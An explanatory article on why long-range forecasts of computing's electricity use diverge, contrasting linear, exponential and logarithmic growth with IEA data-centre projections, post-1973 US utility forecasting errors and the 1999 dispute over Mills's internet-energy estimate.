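# Exponential and linear growth in computing's energy use: why decades-long forecasts go wrong

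## How a growth assumption becomes a forecast

Companies that build power stations and transmission lines have to decide years ahead how much electricity computers will need. A forecast that far ahead rests on an estimate of present use and an assumption about growth, usually that it will be linear or exponential. Linear (or arithmetic) growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage. The two give similar results over five years but can differ several-fold over twenty. Some forecasts of computing's electricity use have been far too high and others far too low.

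Most of these forecasts concern data centres, which house servers, data storage and networking equipment. Companies do most of the training and running of AI models there. On average, servers use about 60% of a modern data centre's electricity, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*. Cooling's share ranges from about 7% at an efficient large site to more than 30% at a poorly run small one.

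### Power, energy and compute

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A heater that draws 1,000 watts (one kilowatt) for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour of energy. Convenient units for whole industries are the gigawatt (GW), which is a million kilowatts, and the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kilowatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt sustained for a year comes to 8.76 TWh. The IEA (2026) puts the world's electricity consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh. In April 2026, the IEA estimated that data centres used 485 TWh of that, equivalent to drawing about 55 GW continuously.

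Developers announce the capacity of data centres in gigawatts, while forecasters project consumption in terawatt-hours. Converting between them needs care because a site with a one-gigawatt grid connection may draw much less than that for years. Operators install servers gradually and often ask for a bigger connection than they need at first.

"Compute" can mean either the number of calculations a machine performs or the number it can perform per second. Calculations are usually counted in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. The energy efficiency of computing is the number of calculations performed per unit of energy, the inverse of energy per calculation. Both measures depend on the precision of the numbers. A chip can do more calculations per joule on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit numbers, so an efficiency figure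 means little unless the precision is given.

### Two formulas, two kinds of chart

Let E₀ be the energy used in the starting year and t the number of years since. Linear growth follows

E(t) = E₀ + at

where a is the fixed yearly addition, in TWh. Exponential growth follows

E(t) = E₀(1 + g)^t

where g is the fixed yearly growth rate, so that 10% growth means multiplying by 1.1 every year.

In the IEA's central projection, data centres' energy use rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. A linear path adds 93 TWh a year. An exponential path grows 14.4% a year, adding 70 TWh in the first year and 120 TWh in the fifth. On an ordinary chart, where each centimetre up the page stands for the same number of terawatt-hours, the linear path is a straight line and the exponential path curves upward.

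A logarithmic scale spaces the numbers differently. Each centimetre stands for the same multiplication, so the distance from 100 to 1,000 equals the distance from 1,000 to 10,000. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives

ln E(t) = ln E₀ + t × ln(1 + g)

which is the equation of a straight line. Its slope, ln(1 + g), is the log growth rate, the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the quantity. For small rates it is close to the ordinary percentage (growth of 2% a year has a log growth rate of 0.0198), and for larger ones it falls behind (14.4% becomes 0.134, and 60% becomes 0.470). Linear growth bends over on this scale and flattens, because a fixed addition is a shrinking share of a growing total. The 93 TWh that would be 19% growth in 2026 would be only 4% growth by 2045.

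Engineers usually plot chip performance on a logarithmic scale, because on a linear scale the early values would be too close to zero to tell apart. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which can make the growth look sustainable even though each further centimetre of the line represents a larger physical increase than any before it.

### What "logarithmic growth" means

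People who talk about forecasts often say that something is growing "logarithmically" when they mean that it makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is exponential growth. In mathematics, a quantity grows logarithmically when it increases in proportion to the logarithm of time, log t. This is nearly the opposite of exponential growth, because the increase slows over time but never stops.

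The confusion can change a forecast by a large factor. One log t curve through the IEA's two figures is E(t) = 485 + 260 × ln(1 + t). It adds 180 TWh in its first year and about 13 TWh in its twentieth, reaching roughly 1,280 TWh in 2045. Exponential growth through the same two figures reaches more than five times as much by then. When a speaker calls growth logarithmic, it is safest to ask whether the yearly additions are getting larger or smaller.

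### One projection carried to 2045

The IEA's published projections of data centres' energy consumption stop at 2035. The agency builds them from industry projections of server shipments, not from a fixed growth rate. But readers often extend a projection for 2030 to later years themselves, and the result depends on what they hold constant.

| Assumption, from 485 TWh in 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 |
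|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth with log t | 950 | 1,110 | 1,200 | 1,280 |
| Same yearly addition (93 TWh) | 950 | 1,415 | 1,880 | 2,350 |
| Same yearly percentage (14.4%) | 950 | 1,860 | 3,640 | 7,100 |
| 2025's own growth rate (17%) | 1,060 | 2,330 | 5,110 | 11,200 |

All figures are in TWh. By 2035 the exponential path is about 30% above the linear one, a gap planners could tolerate. By 2045 the exponential path is three times as high as the linear one. The linear total for 2045 equals 8% of the world's electricity use in 2025, and the exponential total equals 25%. In 2045 alone, the exponential path would add about 900 TWh, nearly twice what all the world's data centres consumed in 2025.

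The last row uses the growth rate from 2025, when data centre consumption rose 17%. If growth continued at that rate, consumption would reach 11,200 TWh in 2045, or 39% of the world's 2025 consumption. A forecast at 17% is 12% higher than one at 14.4% by 2030, and 57% higher by 2045. Consumption doubles about every 5.2 years at 14.4% and about every 4.4 years at 17%, so in twenty years it doubles a little under four times at the lower rate and about four and a half times at the higher one.

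None of these rows is more scientific than the others. They all match the same starting figure, three also match the same 2030 figure, and the arithmetic in each is correct.

### Why a few years of data do not settle the matter

Data from a short period can rarely show whether growth is linear or exponential, because the two forms differ only in curvature and measurement error can easily hide a small amount of it. Between 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030, for example, the linear and exponential paths are never more than 6% apart.

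The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 360 TWh in 2023, over 90 TWh more than in 2020, which puts 2020 at about 270 TWh. The agency's figures for 2024 and 2025 are 415 and 485 TWh. A straight line fitted to these four points by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors, rises 41 TWh a year and comes within 23 TWh of every point. An exponential curve fitted to the logarithms of the same points grows 12% a year and comes within 15 TWh of every point. Extended to 2045, the straight line reaches about 1,290 TWh and the exponential about 4,600 TWh.

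The exponential fits a little better, but its advantage is only 8 TWh at the worst point, far less than the uncertainty in a single past year. EPRINC (2024), an energy-policy research foundation in Washington, reported that the IEA's range for 2022 was 240 to 340 TWh, which is 17% either side of the middle. Some of the uncertainty, such as disagreement about which buildings count as data centres, would move every year's figure together and leave the shape of the curve unchanged, but errors that differ from year to year would change it. The IEA calls data on the sector patchy and points to large gaps in the figures for China, which has about a quarter of the world's consumption.

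A longer record makes it easier to tell linear from exponential growth despite noise. If growth held at 14.4% a year for ten years, a straight line between the first and last points would be 23% too high in the middle. Over twenty years, it would be about double the true figure there. Analysts would notice either error. But longer records also include changes in the growth rate. According to the IEA, data centre consumption grew 3% a year from 2005 to 2015 and 10% a year from 2015 to 2024, then 17% in 2025. A period long enough to distinguish a straight line from a constant-rate exponential is therefore also long enough for the growth rate to have changed, and a single curve fitted to the whole period would not describe any part of it well.

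### Energy as a product of two fast-moving quantities

One reason the rate shifts is that electricity use is not the thing that people decide to increase. They want calculations, and the energy follows from an identity:

energy = calculations × energy per calculation

For decades the number of calculations has risen fast while the energy needed for each has fallen fast. Energy growth is what remains when the fall has offset part of the rise. If calculations grow at a yearly rate c and efficiency at a yearly rate h, then energy grows by the factor

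1 + g = (1 + c) / (1 + h)

and in log growth rates the division becomes a subtraction: ln(1 + g) = ln(1 + c) − ln(1 + h).

A small difference between two large numbers is sensitive to errors in either of them. If the number of calculations grows 60% a year for twenty years, it increases by a factor of about 12,000.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in energy | Energy after 20 years, as a multiple | Starting from 485 TWh |
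|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 1 | 485 TWh |
| 40% | 14.3% | about 14 | about 7,000 TWh |
| 30% | 23.1% | about 64 | about 30,900 TWh |

Computation grows at the same rate in every row. With a 40% gain, energy use grows at almost exactly the rate implied by the IEA's projection to 2030. With a 30% gain, data centres alone would need more electricity in 2045 than the whole world used in 2025.

Those two lower rates are the ends of a published range. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) reports that leading AI chips have improved their performance per watt by roughly 30–40% a year over the past decade, and that the gains have been uneven and are gradually slowing. The range is fairly narrow as a description of the past, but over a twenty-year forecast it produces results that differ by more than a factor of four, even if the 60% figure for computation is right.

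Other measurements do not narrow the IEA's range, which covers chips alone. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered complete machines, including their networking and cooling. It found that the efficiency of the ten leading systems rose 1.34-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, with a 90% interval (a range meant to contain the true value nine times in ten) of 1.25 to 1.43. If the two ends of that interval are projected over twenty years with the same growth in computation, the resulting energy totals differ by a factor of nearly 15.

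The unit of measurement matters as much as the statistics. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a cost model for AI-generated content, tracked the rated power of data-centre chips against their rated speed and found that energy per calculation fell about 31% a year at 16-bit precision. That is equivalent to a 45% annual gain in calculations per unit of energy, since 1/0.69 is 1.45. The two rates are easy to confuse, and doing so produces a large error over twenty years. At the lowest precision each chip supports, the same chips' energy per calculation fell about 42% a year, which is a 72% gain in calculations per unit of energy.

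A forecaster who compared that 72% with 60% annual growth in computation would conclude that energy use would fall to less than a quarter of its present level in twenty years. That conclusion would be sound only if the 60% also counted calculations at the lowest available precision. If it counted 16-bit calculations, the forecaster would have multiplied the number of one kind of calculation by the energy used per calculation of another kind, and the identity would no longer hold.

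Averages over several years also hide changes of pace. In the same data, a trillion 16-bit calculations took 14.14 joules on Nvidia's P100 chip of 2016, 1.28 joules on the A100 of 2020 and 0.44 joules on the B200 of 2024. Efficiency therefore rose by an average of 82% a year from 2016 to 2020, but only 31% a year from 2020 to 2024. A forecast made in 2020 using the earlier rate would have greatly overestimated efficiency in 2024.

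### Savings that compound and savings that happen once

The efficiency of a data centre also lags behind that of the newest chips, because old servers stay in use for years after better chips go on sale. Savings outside the computing equipment are limited too. Data centre operators track power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a site's total electricity to the part that reaches the computing equipment. The IEA gives 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large facilities and 1.5 to 1.7 for older ones. Moving from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts a site's electricity use by a quarter, but the ratio cannot go below 1, so the saving cannot be repeated. With consumption growing 14.4% a year, a one-off cut of a quarter across every data centre in the world would offset about two years of growth.

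Energy use also depends on what the calculations are for. The IEA finds that the energy needed per AI task has recently dropped at least tenfold a year, far faster than chips have improved, because developers have also made models and the software around them leaner. Google reported a 33-fold reduction in energy per prompt over the twelve months to May 2025. Yet the electricity used by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, because more people used AI and they used it for heavier work. Generating video, or having software agents work through many steps unattended, can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a short text reply. By contrast, the IEA calculates that ten billion simple text queries a day, at a generous one watt-hour each, would use about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres consume.

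Efficiency and the amount of computation also influence each other. Greater efficiency makes computation cheaper, which encourages people to use more of it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox when the extra use outweighs the saving. A forecaster who assumes a larger efficiency gain therefore also has to reconsider how much computation will be done. The size of this response is hard to predict, and it may well differ between a period when people mostly want the same services for less money and one when each drop in cost opens up new uses.

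In the decade to around 2015, internet traffic, mobile broadband subscriptions and active social media accounts all grew by more than 25% a year, while data centres' electricity use grew by 3% a year. Growth in those measures of demand then slowed, but growth in electricity use rose to 10% a year. The IEA attributes this to slower gains in several kinds of efficiency, including those from moving small company server rooms into large shared facilities, and to growth in the number of servers, which rose from 4% to 8% a year. An analyst in 2015 who correctly predicted the slowdown in traffic, and forecast electricity use from that alone, would have expected growth in electricity use to slow as well.

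## US electricity planning after 1973: a steady percentage that stopped

From the end of the Second World War until 1973, US electricity use grew by about 7% a year, doubling roughly every ten years. Electric utilities ordered power plants assuming this growth would continue. After 1973, growth fell to less than half its former rate, and by the end of 1982 utilities had cancelled orders for 100 nuclear reactors.

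The growth had been unusually steady. According to yearly figures in the Federal Energy Administration's *National Energy Outlook* (1976), electricity consumption rose from 683 TWh in 1960 to 1,703 TWh in 1973, an average of 7.3% a year. Annual growth ranged from 5.4% to 9.0% over those thirteen years, but in 1974 consumption fell by 0.1%.

### How the growth sustained itself

For most of the postwar period, new power plants were larger and more efficient than older ones, so the average cost of a kilowatt-hour fell as utilities expanded. State regulators based prices on utilities' past costs, so prices also fell, after a delay. Lower prices led people to use more electricity, which gave utilities a reason to build more large plants. Feedback like this can sustain exponential growth, but here it depended on new plants continuing to lower costs.

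The inflation-adjusted cost of a kilowatt of new generating capacity fell until about 1970 and then rose. Large plants started in 1973 cost about three times as much to build as those started in 1967, not counting the extra interest and inflation from longer construction times. Fuel costs per kilowatt-hour rose 44% between 1970 and 1973. Consumption still grew by 7.6% in 1972 and 8.0% in 1973, probably in part because regulated prices lagged behind costs.

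In the early 1970s, most utilities forecast demand by extending a simple trend line and took no account of electricity prices or the size of the economy, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984), a chapter in a report on nuclear power for the US Congress.

### The fan of forecasts

Utilities filed ten-year forecasts with an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC, originally the National Electric Reliability Council). The Office of Technology Assessment plotted the council's successive forecasts of summer peak demand, the highest demand of the season, which determines how much generating capacity a utility needs. From 1974 onwards, each year's forecast was lower than the one before, but for years the new forecasts still rose too steeply. The plotted lines spread out like a fan, so economists came to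 call the chart the NERC fan, as in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989).

A later summary from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, lists the growth rates behind the council's forecasts from 1977 onwards. Actual growth in the 1980s was about half the roughly 6% a year that some forecasters had expected, so the last column below uses 3% a year as a rough comparison.

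| Year of forecast | Forecast growth per year | Demand after ten years, as a multiple | Error if demand grew 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 1.74 | 30% too high |
| 1979 | 4.7% | 1.58 | 18% too high |
| 1981 | 3.4% | 1.40 | 4% too high |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 1.32 | 2% too low |
| 1985 | 2.2% | 1.24 | 8% too low |

The yardstick probably makes the 1977 forecast look more accurate than it was, because demand was weak around 1980. The Office of Technology Assessment put growth at 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982, against 7.1% from 1960 to 1972. If demand had kept growing at 2.6% a year, the 1977 forecast would have been 35% too high after ten years. If a utility had extended the 7.1% trend from 1973, its forecast for 1982 would have been 47% too high. Had the same difference in growth rates lasted twenty years, its forecast would have been 2.4 times actual demand.

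By the late 1980s the council's forecasts were slightly too low. Hudson (1993), in *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, criticised the council for being too confident in its next forecasts, which gave an 80% chance that peak demand would grow by between 0.7% and 2.9% a year from 1991 to 2001. That range was too narrow to include the 4% the council had forecast about a decade earlier. The council later admitted that it had underestimated demand, which had grown about 3% a year for ten years on the grid serving the east of the country, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Revamping forecasts, NERC concedes it underestimated demand*. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) found that utilities' forecasts were again mostly too high between 2009 and 2023.

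### Why demand slowed

Arab oil producers imposed an embargo in October 1973, and a coal strike followed in 1974. Utilities' average fuel cost per kilowatt-hour nearly doubled in a year, and the price of electricity rose 24%. The *National Energy Outlook* reports that prices rose 39% in New England, where consumption fell 2.2%, but only 9% in the Mountain states, where consumption grew 5.8%. The link between price and consumption was loose, since consumption barely grew in the states from Minnesota to Kansas, where the price rise was also small.

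The price of electricity rose about 4% a year faster than inflation from 1970 to 1982, after falling in real terms for two decades. Recession reduced housebuilding and slowed commercial and industrial expansion. Governments set efficiency standards for appliances, utilities paid customers to save energy, and some factories began to generate their own power.

A weaker economy accounts for only part of the slowdown. In the 1960s electricity use grew about twice as fast as the US economy, but in the 1970s the two grew at about the same rate. A forecaster who predicted the recessions correctly but still used the old ratio would have overestimated electricity use.

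National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, a study of the council's forecasts from 1974 to 1983, attributed the errors to the unexpected economic slowdown and a mistake about prices. Forecasters either did not expect high prices to last or underestimated how strongly customers would respond to them. The study did not settle which mistake mattered more. The difference is important because better price forecasts would have corrected only the first.

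### Why forecasters took a decade to adjust

At first it was unclear whether the old trend had ended. In 1975 homes used 6.2% more electricity than the year before and small commercial customers 7.0% more, while large industrial customers used 4.7% less. This looked like the effect of an ordinary recession, with the old trend otherwise returning. The Federal Energy Administration forecast growth of 5.4% a year for the next decade and warned that growth might return to 7% if the economy recovered.

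Utilities also feared shortages. A large plant took about ten years to plan and build, so a company that waited for proof of renewed growth might not have the capacity in time. The *National Energy Outlook* warned that some utilities were deferring plants because they expected to buy power from neighbours, which might be deferring plants for the same reason. It also estimated that if utilities built for 6.4% growth and got 5.4%, carrying the unused capacity would cost $7 billion, or 7.6% of their revenues.

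So forecasters revised in small steps. Between 1977 and 1984 the council's forecast growth rate fell by an average of just under half a percentage point a year, although it had started almost three points too high. Hudson saw similar caution after 1987, when demand began to exceed the forecasts. Utilities raised each new forecast by little more than the latest year's error. Such small revisions are sensible if the errors are random, but they correct the forecast slowly when the growth rate has changed.

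Meanwhile, plants that utilities had begun before the slowdown kept entering service. The reserve margin, the percentage by which available capacity exceeds peak demand, rose from about 21% in 1973 to a high of about 37%. Planners at the time considered 20% sufficient.

### Cancelled reactors and the Washington default

By the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, which made up 45% of all the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered. The utilities had already spent about $10 billion on these reactors, nearly 7% of their spending on power plant construction over the period, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983).

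Utilities often gave several reasons for cancelling a reactor. They cited lower demand forecasts for about half the cancellations, difficulty in raising money for 44 reactors, and changing regulation for 37. Adjusted for inflation, nuclear construction costs had risen more than fivefold between plants finished in 1971 and those due in the 1980s. The Energy Information Administration judged that many of the cancelled plants would have saved money if completed, by replacing electricity from oil and gas.

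The Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency formed by 23 public utilities in Washington State, had the best-known failure. Demand in the Pacific Northwest had grown 7% a year, and the region's utilities expected the same for the 1970s. By 1974 the agency had committed to five nuclear plants. The GAO, Congress's auditor, later found that the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells the region's hydroelectric power, had contributed to the regional demand forecast and defended it while endorsing the need for more plants.

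Demand grew 4% a year in the 1970s, and by 1983 forecasters expected 2% a year for the rest of the century, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983). A forecast of 7% a year was therefore a third too high after ten years. If it had been extended to 1990, it would have been more than twice as high as demand, assuming demand grew 2% a year in the 1980s.

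The estimated cost of the five plants rose from $7 billion in the mid-1970s to $24 billion in 1982. Utilities passed their costs on, and the average retail price of electricity in the region rose from 1.7 to 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour between 1979 and 1983. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco concluded that higher prices had slowed demand. This reversed the postwar feedback, because the cost of plants built to meet expected demand was now discouraging that demand. Because this price rise came after 1979, it explains the low forecasts for the 1980s better than it explains the slower growth of the 1970s.

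In January 1982 the agency cancelled plants 4 and 5. Eighty-eight utilities had signed contracts to pay $7 billion in principal and interest over thirty years, whether or not the plants ever produced electricity. Many of the utilities went to court. In 1983 the state's Supreme Court ruled that several of them had lacked the authority to sign, and the agency defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal bond default in US history. Plant 2 began operating in 1984, and the agency formally abandoned plants 1 and 3 in 1994, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*.

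### Forecasts for the year 2000

The errors were as large for energy in general. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared long-range forecasts of US energy use with actual use in 2000. Most of these forecasts covered primary energy, which includes the fuel burned in power stations, cars and furnaces. The United States used 103 exajoules of primary energy in 2000 (one exajoule is about 278 TWh), which was at the very bottom of the range in a government review of dozens of forecasts from the 1970s.

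In 1972 Dupree and West of the Department of the Interior forecast 201 exajoules, nearly double the outcome. They assumed growth of 3.6% a year, but the actual rate was a little over 1%. A revision in 1975, after the embargo, lowered the forecast to 172 exajoules, which removed less than a third of the error.

More elaborate methods did not help much. In 1979, the economists Hudson and Jorgenson forecast energy use of 168 exajoules in 2000, using a model that estimated how energy use responds to prices and income. The oil and electricity prices they assumed were close to the actual prices in 2000, yet their forecast was more than 60% too high. Later researchers could make models of this type match the outcome only by entering prices several times higher than the real ones. They blamed the models' inability to represent how people develop more efficient technology. This suggests that the model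 underestimated how energy use would respond to prices, rather than that the price forecast was bad, though the evidence is for total energy use and not electricity alone.

The share of US primary energy used to generate electricity had grown 2.6% a year, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Chauncey Starr, another forecaster, extended that line to about 50% in 2000, but the actual share was 33%. A share cannot exceed 100%, so the line had to bend eventually. Starr did not consider where it would bend, a mistake that the logarithmic chart helped to conceal.

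An accurate forecast did not prove that the method behind it was sound. A 1963 study by Resources for the Future, a research institute, was almost exactly right about energy use in 1980, but only because two errors cancelled out. It had forecast too little growth for the 1960s and too much for the 1970s. Its forecast for 2000 was 37% too high.

Craig and colleagues concluded that forecasters from 1950 to 1980 also systematically underestimated their uncertainty. Almost none considered the actual outcome plausible.

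### The forecasters who expected less

Some people foresaw slower growth, mostly by studying what energy was used for. In the 1970s, analysts at the California Energy Commission noticed that nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning. Few households were left to buy it, so the analysts expected this source of growth to fade and correctly predicted that the state's electricity growth would slow. They could have been wrong if people had built much larger houses or kept them much cooler, but electricity use for home air conditioning changed little between 1975 and 1999.

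In 1976 Amory Lovins, an advocate of energy efficiency and renewable power, published a scenario that was almost exactly right about total US energy use in 2000. It drew on engineering calculations of how much energy better equipment could save. But it had energy use falling by the end of the century, when use was rising 1.7% a year, and it included no nuclear power in 2000, when nuclear plants supplied about 8% of US primary energy. The scenario was an argument for a policy rather than a prediction of what would happen without one. The Ford Foundation's Energy Policy Project had argued in 1974 that regulation could greatly reduce the growth of energy use.

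Many experts dismissed this work. In a survey of close to 200 energy specialists, those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave the Lovins study an E for quality, the lowest grade, and the Ford project a D. Those who favoured conservation gave both an A minus. Experts in the 1970s had no consensus, and a utility executive who trusted only like-minded ones would have had little reason to doubt the old trend.

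### What planners could have known in 1973

The consumption record alone gave almost no warning of the slowdown. If a statistician in 1973 had treated the growth rates of the previous thirteen years as random variation around a fixed average, the 90% interval for average growth over the next ten years would have been about 6.4% to 8.1%. Growth from 1973 to 1982 averaged 2.6%. The earlier data could be used to estimate how much the rate varied while conditions stayed the same, but not how far it might fall if they changed.

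By 1973 utilities had reason to doubt that electricity would keep getting cheaper, because they knew that new plants had become more expensive and that fuel prices were rising. Planners at the oil company Shell had also worked through scenarios in which a few producing countries restricted supply. Nobody could have known the date of the embargo, and a planner could not have predicted from rising costs alone that growth would be 2.6% rather than, say, 5%. But rising costs did justify a much wider range of forecasts than past growth suggested.

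By 1975, when the Washington agency began building four of its five plants, planners knew that national electricity use had stopped growing the year before and that prices had jumped. A utility unsure whether demand would grow by 3% or 7% could still have delayed its largest projects and relied on plants that were faster to build. Coal plants took 40 to 50% less time to build than nuclear plants, and gas turbines took even less.

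However, this flexibility depended on oil. The *National Energy Outlook* estimated that if demand returned to 7% growth and utilities met the extra demand with turbines, the country would need about two million more barrels of oil a day by 1985. Two years after the embargo, that was a strong argument for continuing to build reactors.

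## The 1999 forecast that the internet would take half of US electricity

In May 1999, Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", in which the columnist Peter Huber and the technology analyst Mark Mills estimated that the internet already used 290 TWh a year, or about 8% of US electricity. They put the total at 13% when they included computers and chips with no internet connection. They thought half the grid could be powering the digital economy within ten years. Huber and Mills misjudged both current use and growth, whereas utilities in the 1970s knew how much electricity their customers used and misjudged only the growth.

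Their numbers came from Mills's report *The Internet Begins with Coal*, which the Greening Earth Society published the same month. The society, where Mills was science adviser, was an offshoot of the Western Fuels Association, a coal supplier. Fredrick Palmer was both the society's president and the association's chief executive, according to the witness list in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Credit for Early Action* (2000). Amory Lovins, the efficiency advocate, complained that the Forbes article did not mention this backing. Mills replied that the report named the society on its cover. Lovins released their emails, which also reproduce the article, as *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999).

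### How Mills reached 8%

Mills made a bottom-up estimate. For each of eight kinds of equipment, he multiplied the number of units by the power each drew and the hours it ran. For example, 4 million web servers each drawing 1.5 kW all year would use about 52 TWh.

In December 1999, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, checked each item. In *Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"*, they cut the total from 295 to 36 TWh, a factor of about eight.

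| Equipment | Units (Mills) | Per unit, Mills | TWh, Mills | Per unit, Berkeley | TWh, Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at internet companies | 33,000 | 250 kW | 72 | 19.2 kW | 5.5 |
| Web servers | 4 million | 1.5 kW | 52 | 0.3 kW, and a fifth as many | 2.1 |
| Telephone exchanges | 10,000 | 500 kW | 43 | about 55 kW | 4.8 |
| Office PCs | 40 million | 1–2 kW when on | 44 | 0.2–0.4 kW | 7.2 |
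| Home PCs | 41 million | 1 kW when on | 31 | 0.2 kW | 5.0 |
| Internet routers | 2 million | 1 kW | 16 | 0.3 kW | 4.8 |
| Local network routers | 1 million | 1 kW | 8 | 0.05 kW | 0.4 |
| Manufacturing | 19.5 million | 1,500 kWh | 29 | 300 kWh | 6.0 |
| Total | | | 295 | | 36 |

### The growth that the forecast needed

Huber and Mills gave no growth rate for the decade ahead. They pointed out that web traffic was doubling every three months and that 20 million more PCs were going online each year. For the digital share of US electricity to rise from 13% to 50% in ten years, it would have had to grow 14.4% a year. They also wrote that total US consumption was growing about 3% a year. If that continued, digital consumption would have had to grow almost 18% a year.

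These figures are hard to reconcile. At 3% annual growth, total consumption would have been 34% higher after ten years. Even if computers had taken all of that increase, their share would have reached only 35%. For computers to reach half, all other uses of electricity combined would have had to fall by 23%.

Mills's report was more cautious than the article. According to Lovins, it forecast that the share would reach 30–50% within two decades. If electricity use had grown steadily by 3% a year and computers had taken half of that growth, their share would have been about 30% after twenty years. If they had taken all of it, their share would have been about 52%. Mills may not have calculated his range this way, but it was arithmetically possible from his starting figure.

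### The Berkeley corrections

The largest cut was to the estimate for mainframes. Mills assumed that each used 250 kW, half for the computer and half for cooling, but his source for the number of mainframes included any computer that cost more than $350,000. Berkeley's own new supercomputer, which had about 600 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, drew 150 kW.

Mills cited as an example an IBM mainframe with a rated power of at most 6.4 kW. Rated power is the most a machine's power supply can draw, and electronic equipment typically uses a third to a half of it. Koomey and colleagues therefore started from 3.2 kW, quadrupled it to allow for attached equipment and added 50% for cooling.

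Mills had used the number of websites as the number of web servers. One server can host dozens of sites, and the researchers assumed five per server. They also cut the power per server to a fifth of his figure, so their estimate of the servers' total electricity use was one twenty-fifth of his.

Mills assumed that 25,000 telephone exchanges used 500 kW each and attributed 40% of this to the internet, which is equivalent to the 10,000 exchanges in the table. The researchers instead multiplied a phone company's figure of about 3.3 kWh per thousand minutes of calls by the 3.6 trillion minutes a year in federal data. This gave 12 TWh a year for the exchanges, and they kept Mills's 40% share for the internet.

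Mills assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts. Measurements showed about 40 watts for the computer and 90 for a 17-inch monitor, and one person's share of an office printer added at most 8. The researchers used 200 watts, which they considered too high. They also reduced the typical time online from 12 hours a week to 7, because survey results ranged from 2 to 12. They found that only the largest routers drew close to 1,000 watts. Their figure for manufacturing was an upper limit, based on emissions data from the Japanese computer maker NEC.

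Some of these replacements were guesses too, and the researchers called their results preliminary. But the conclusion does not depend on any single replacement. If every server had hosted a single site, for example, the total would have been 44 TWh, still less than a sixth of Mills's figure.

### Mills's answers

Mills argued that his critics had misread the 1,000 watts. He meant it to include network equipment "behind the wall" as well as the machine on the desk, and he said the relevant measure was energy used over a year. A 1,000-watt load running 12 hours a week uses about 620 kWh a year. His critics' own figure, an average of 60 watts around the clock, comes to 525 kWh.

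This narrows the disagreement about PCs in general, but not about the internet. The 525 kWh covers everything people do on an office PC, while Mills's 12 hours, about a third of the working week, covered only internet use. In *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, Koomey (2000) calculated that an office PC used about 140 kWh a year for the internet. Lovins added that Mills might have counted some network equipment twice, because routers and servers had their own lines in his table.

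Mills also relied on a federal survey, which he said showed that PCs in commercial buildings used 98 TWh in 1995. Lovins looked up the survey and found that the figure covered all office equipment, including mainframes, photocopiers and cash registers.

Mills's most persistent objection was that his critics had not offered a national total of their own. Lovins replied that they needed only to show that his assumptions were wrong. In August 1999 Mills wrote that a constructive discussion required complete national totals from both sides, and he did not answer Lovins's detailed questions.

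The following year, the Berkeley group counted all office and network equipment, because they saw no sensible way to decide how much of a PC's electricity belonged to the internet. Berkeley Lab (2001) put this equipment's use at 74 TWh in 1999. Koomey added 12 TWh for telephone exchanges and at most 21 TWh for manufacturing, which brought the total to 3.2% of US electricity. Huber and Mills's comparable figure was 13%, so their estimates were about four times too high for all digital equipment and about eight times too high for the internet alone.

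Mills defended his numbers before a House subcommittee in February 2000, at a hearing about the digital economy and the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. He said a survey by the internet company Netcraft had confirmed his estimate of 4 million web servers. Koomey pointed out that Netcraft counted each domain name as a separate server, even when many shared one machine.

Mills also reminded the subcommittee that in 1980 and 1981 some efficiency advocates had expected electricity demand to stop growing, but it had since grown by nearly 60%. That was a good reason to distrust forecasts of no growth, but it wasn't evidence of how much power a router used.

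### No surge in the national figures

If the internet had been adding demand as fast as Mills believed, total electricity use should have accelerated. Jay Hakes, head of the Energy Information Administration, testified that US electricity sales had grown 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and 2.1% a year since. Joseph Romm, a former Energy Department official, told the same hearing that the slowdown came as economic growth sped up. The transcript is in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Kyoto and the Internet* (2000).

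Mills told Lovins that in his model, all computers used about 6% of US electricity in 1995. A rise from there to his figure of 13% for 1998 would have added about 240 TWh. Total US electricity sales grew 2.1% a year, or about 200 TWh over those three years, so all other electricity use would have had to fall during an economic boom.

The national totals could rule out an increase that large, but they could not show how fast computers' consumption was growing. A sector that uses 3% of the total and grows 10% a year adds only 0.3 percentage points to national growth, which a mild winter can hide. Koomey acknowledged that settling the matter would take several more years of national data, and relied mainly on the equipment measurements.

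### Separating the level error from the growth error

A forecast can start from the wrong level or assume the wrong growth rate. If the starting level is four times too high and the growth rate is right, the forecast is four times too high in every later year. On a logarithmic chart, the forecast line is parallel to the true line and above it. If only the growth rate is wrong, the two lines start together and move apart.

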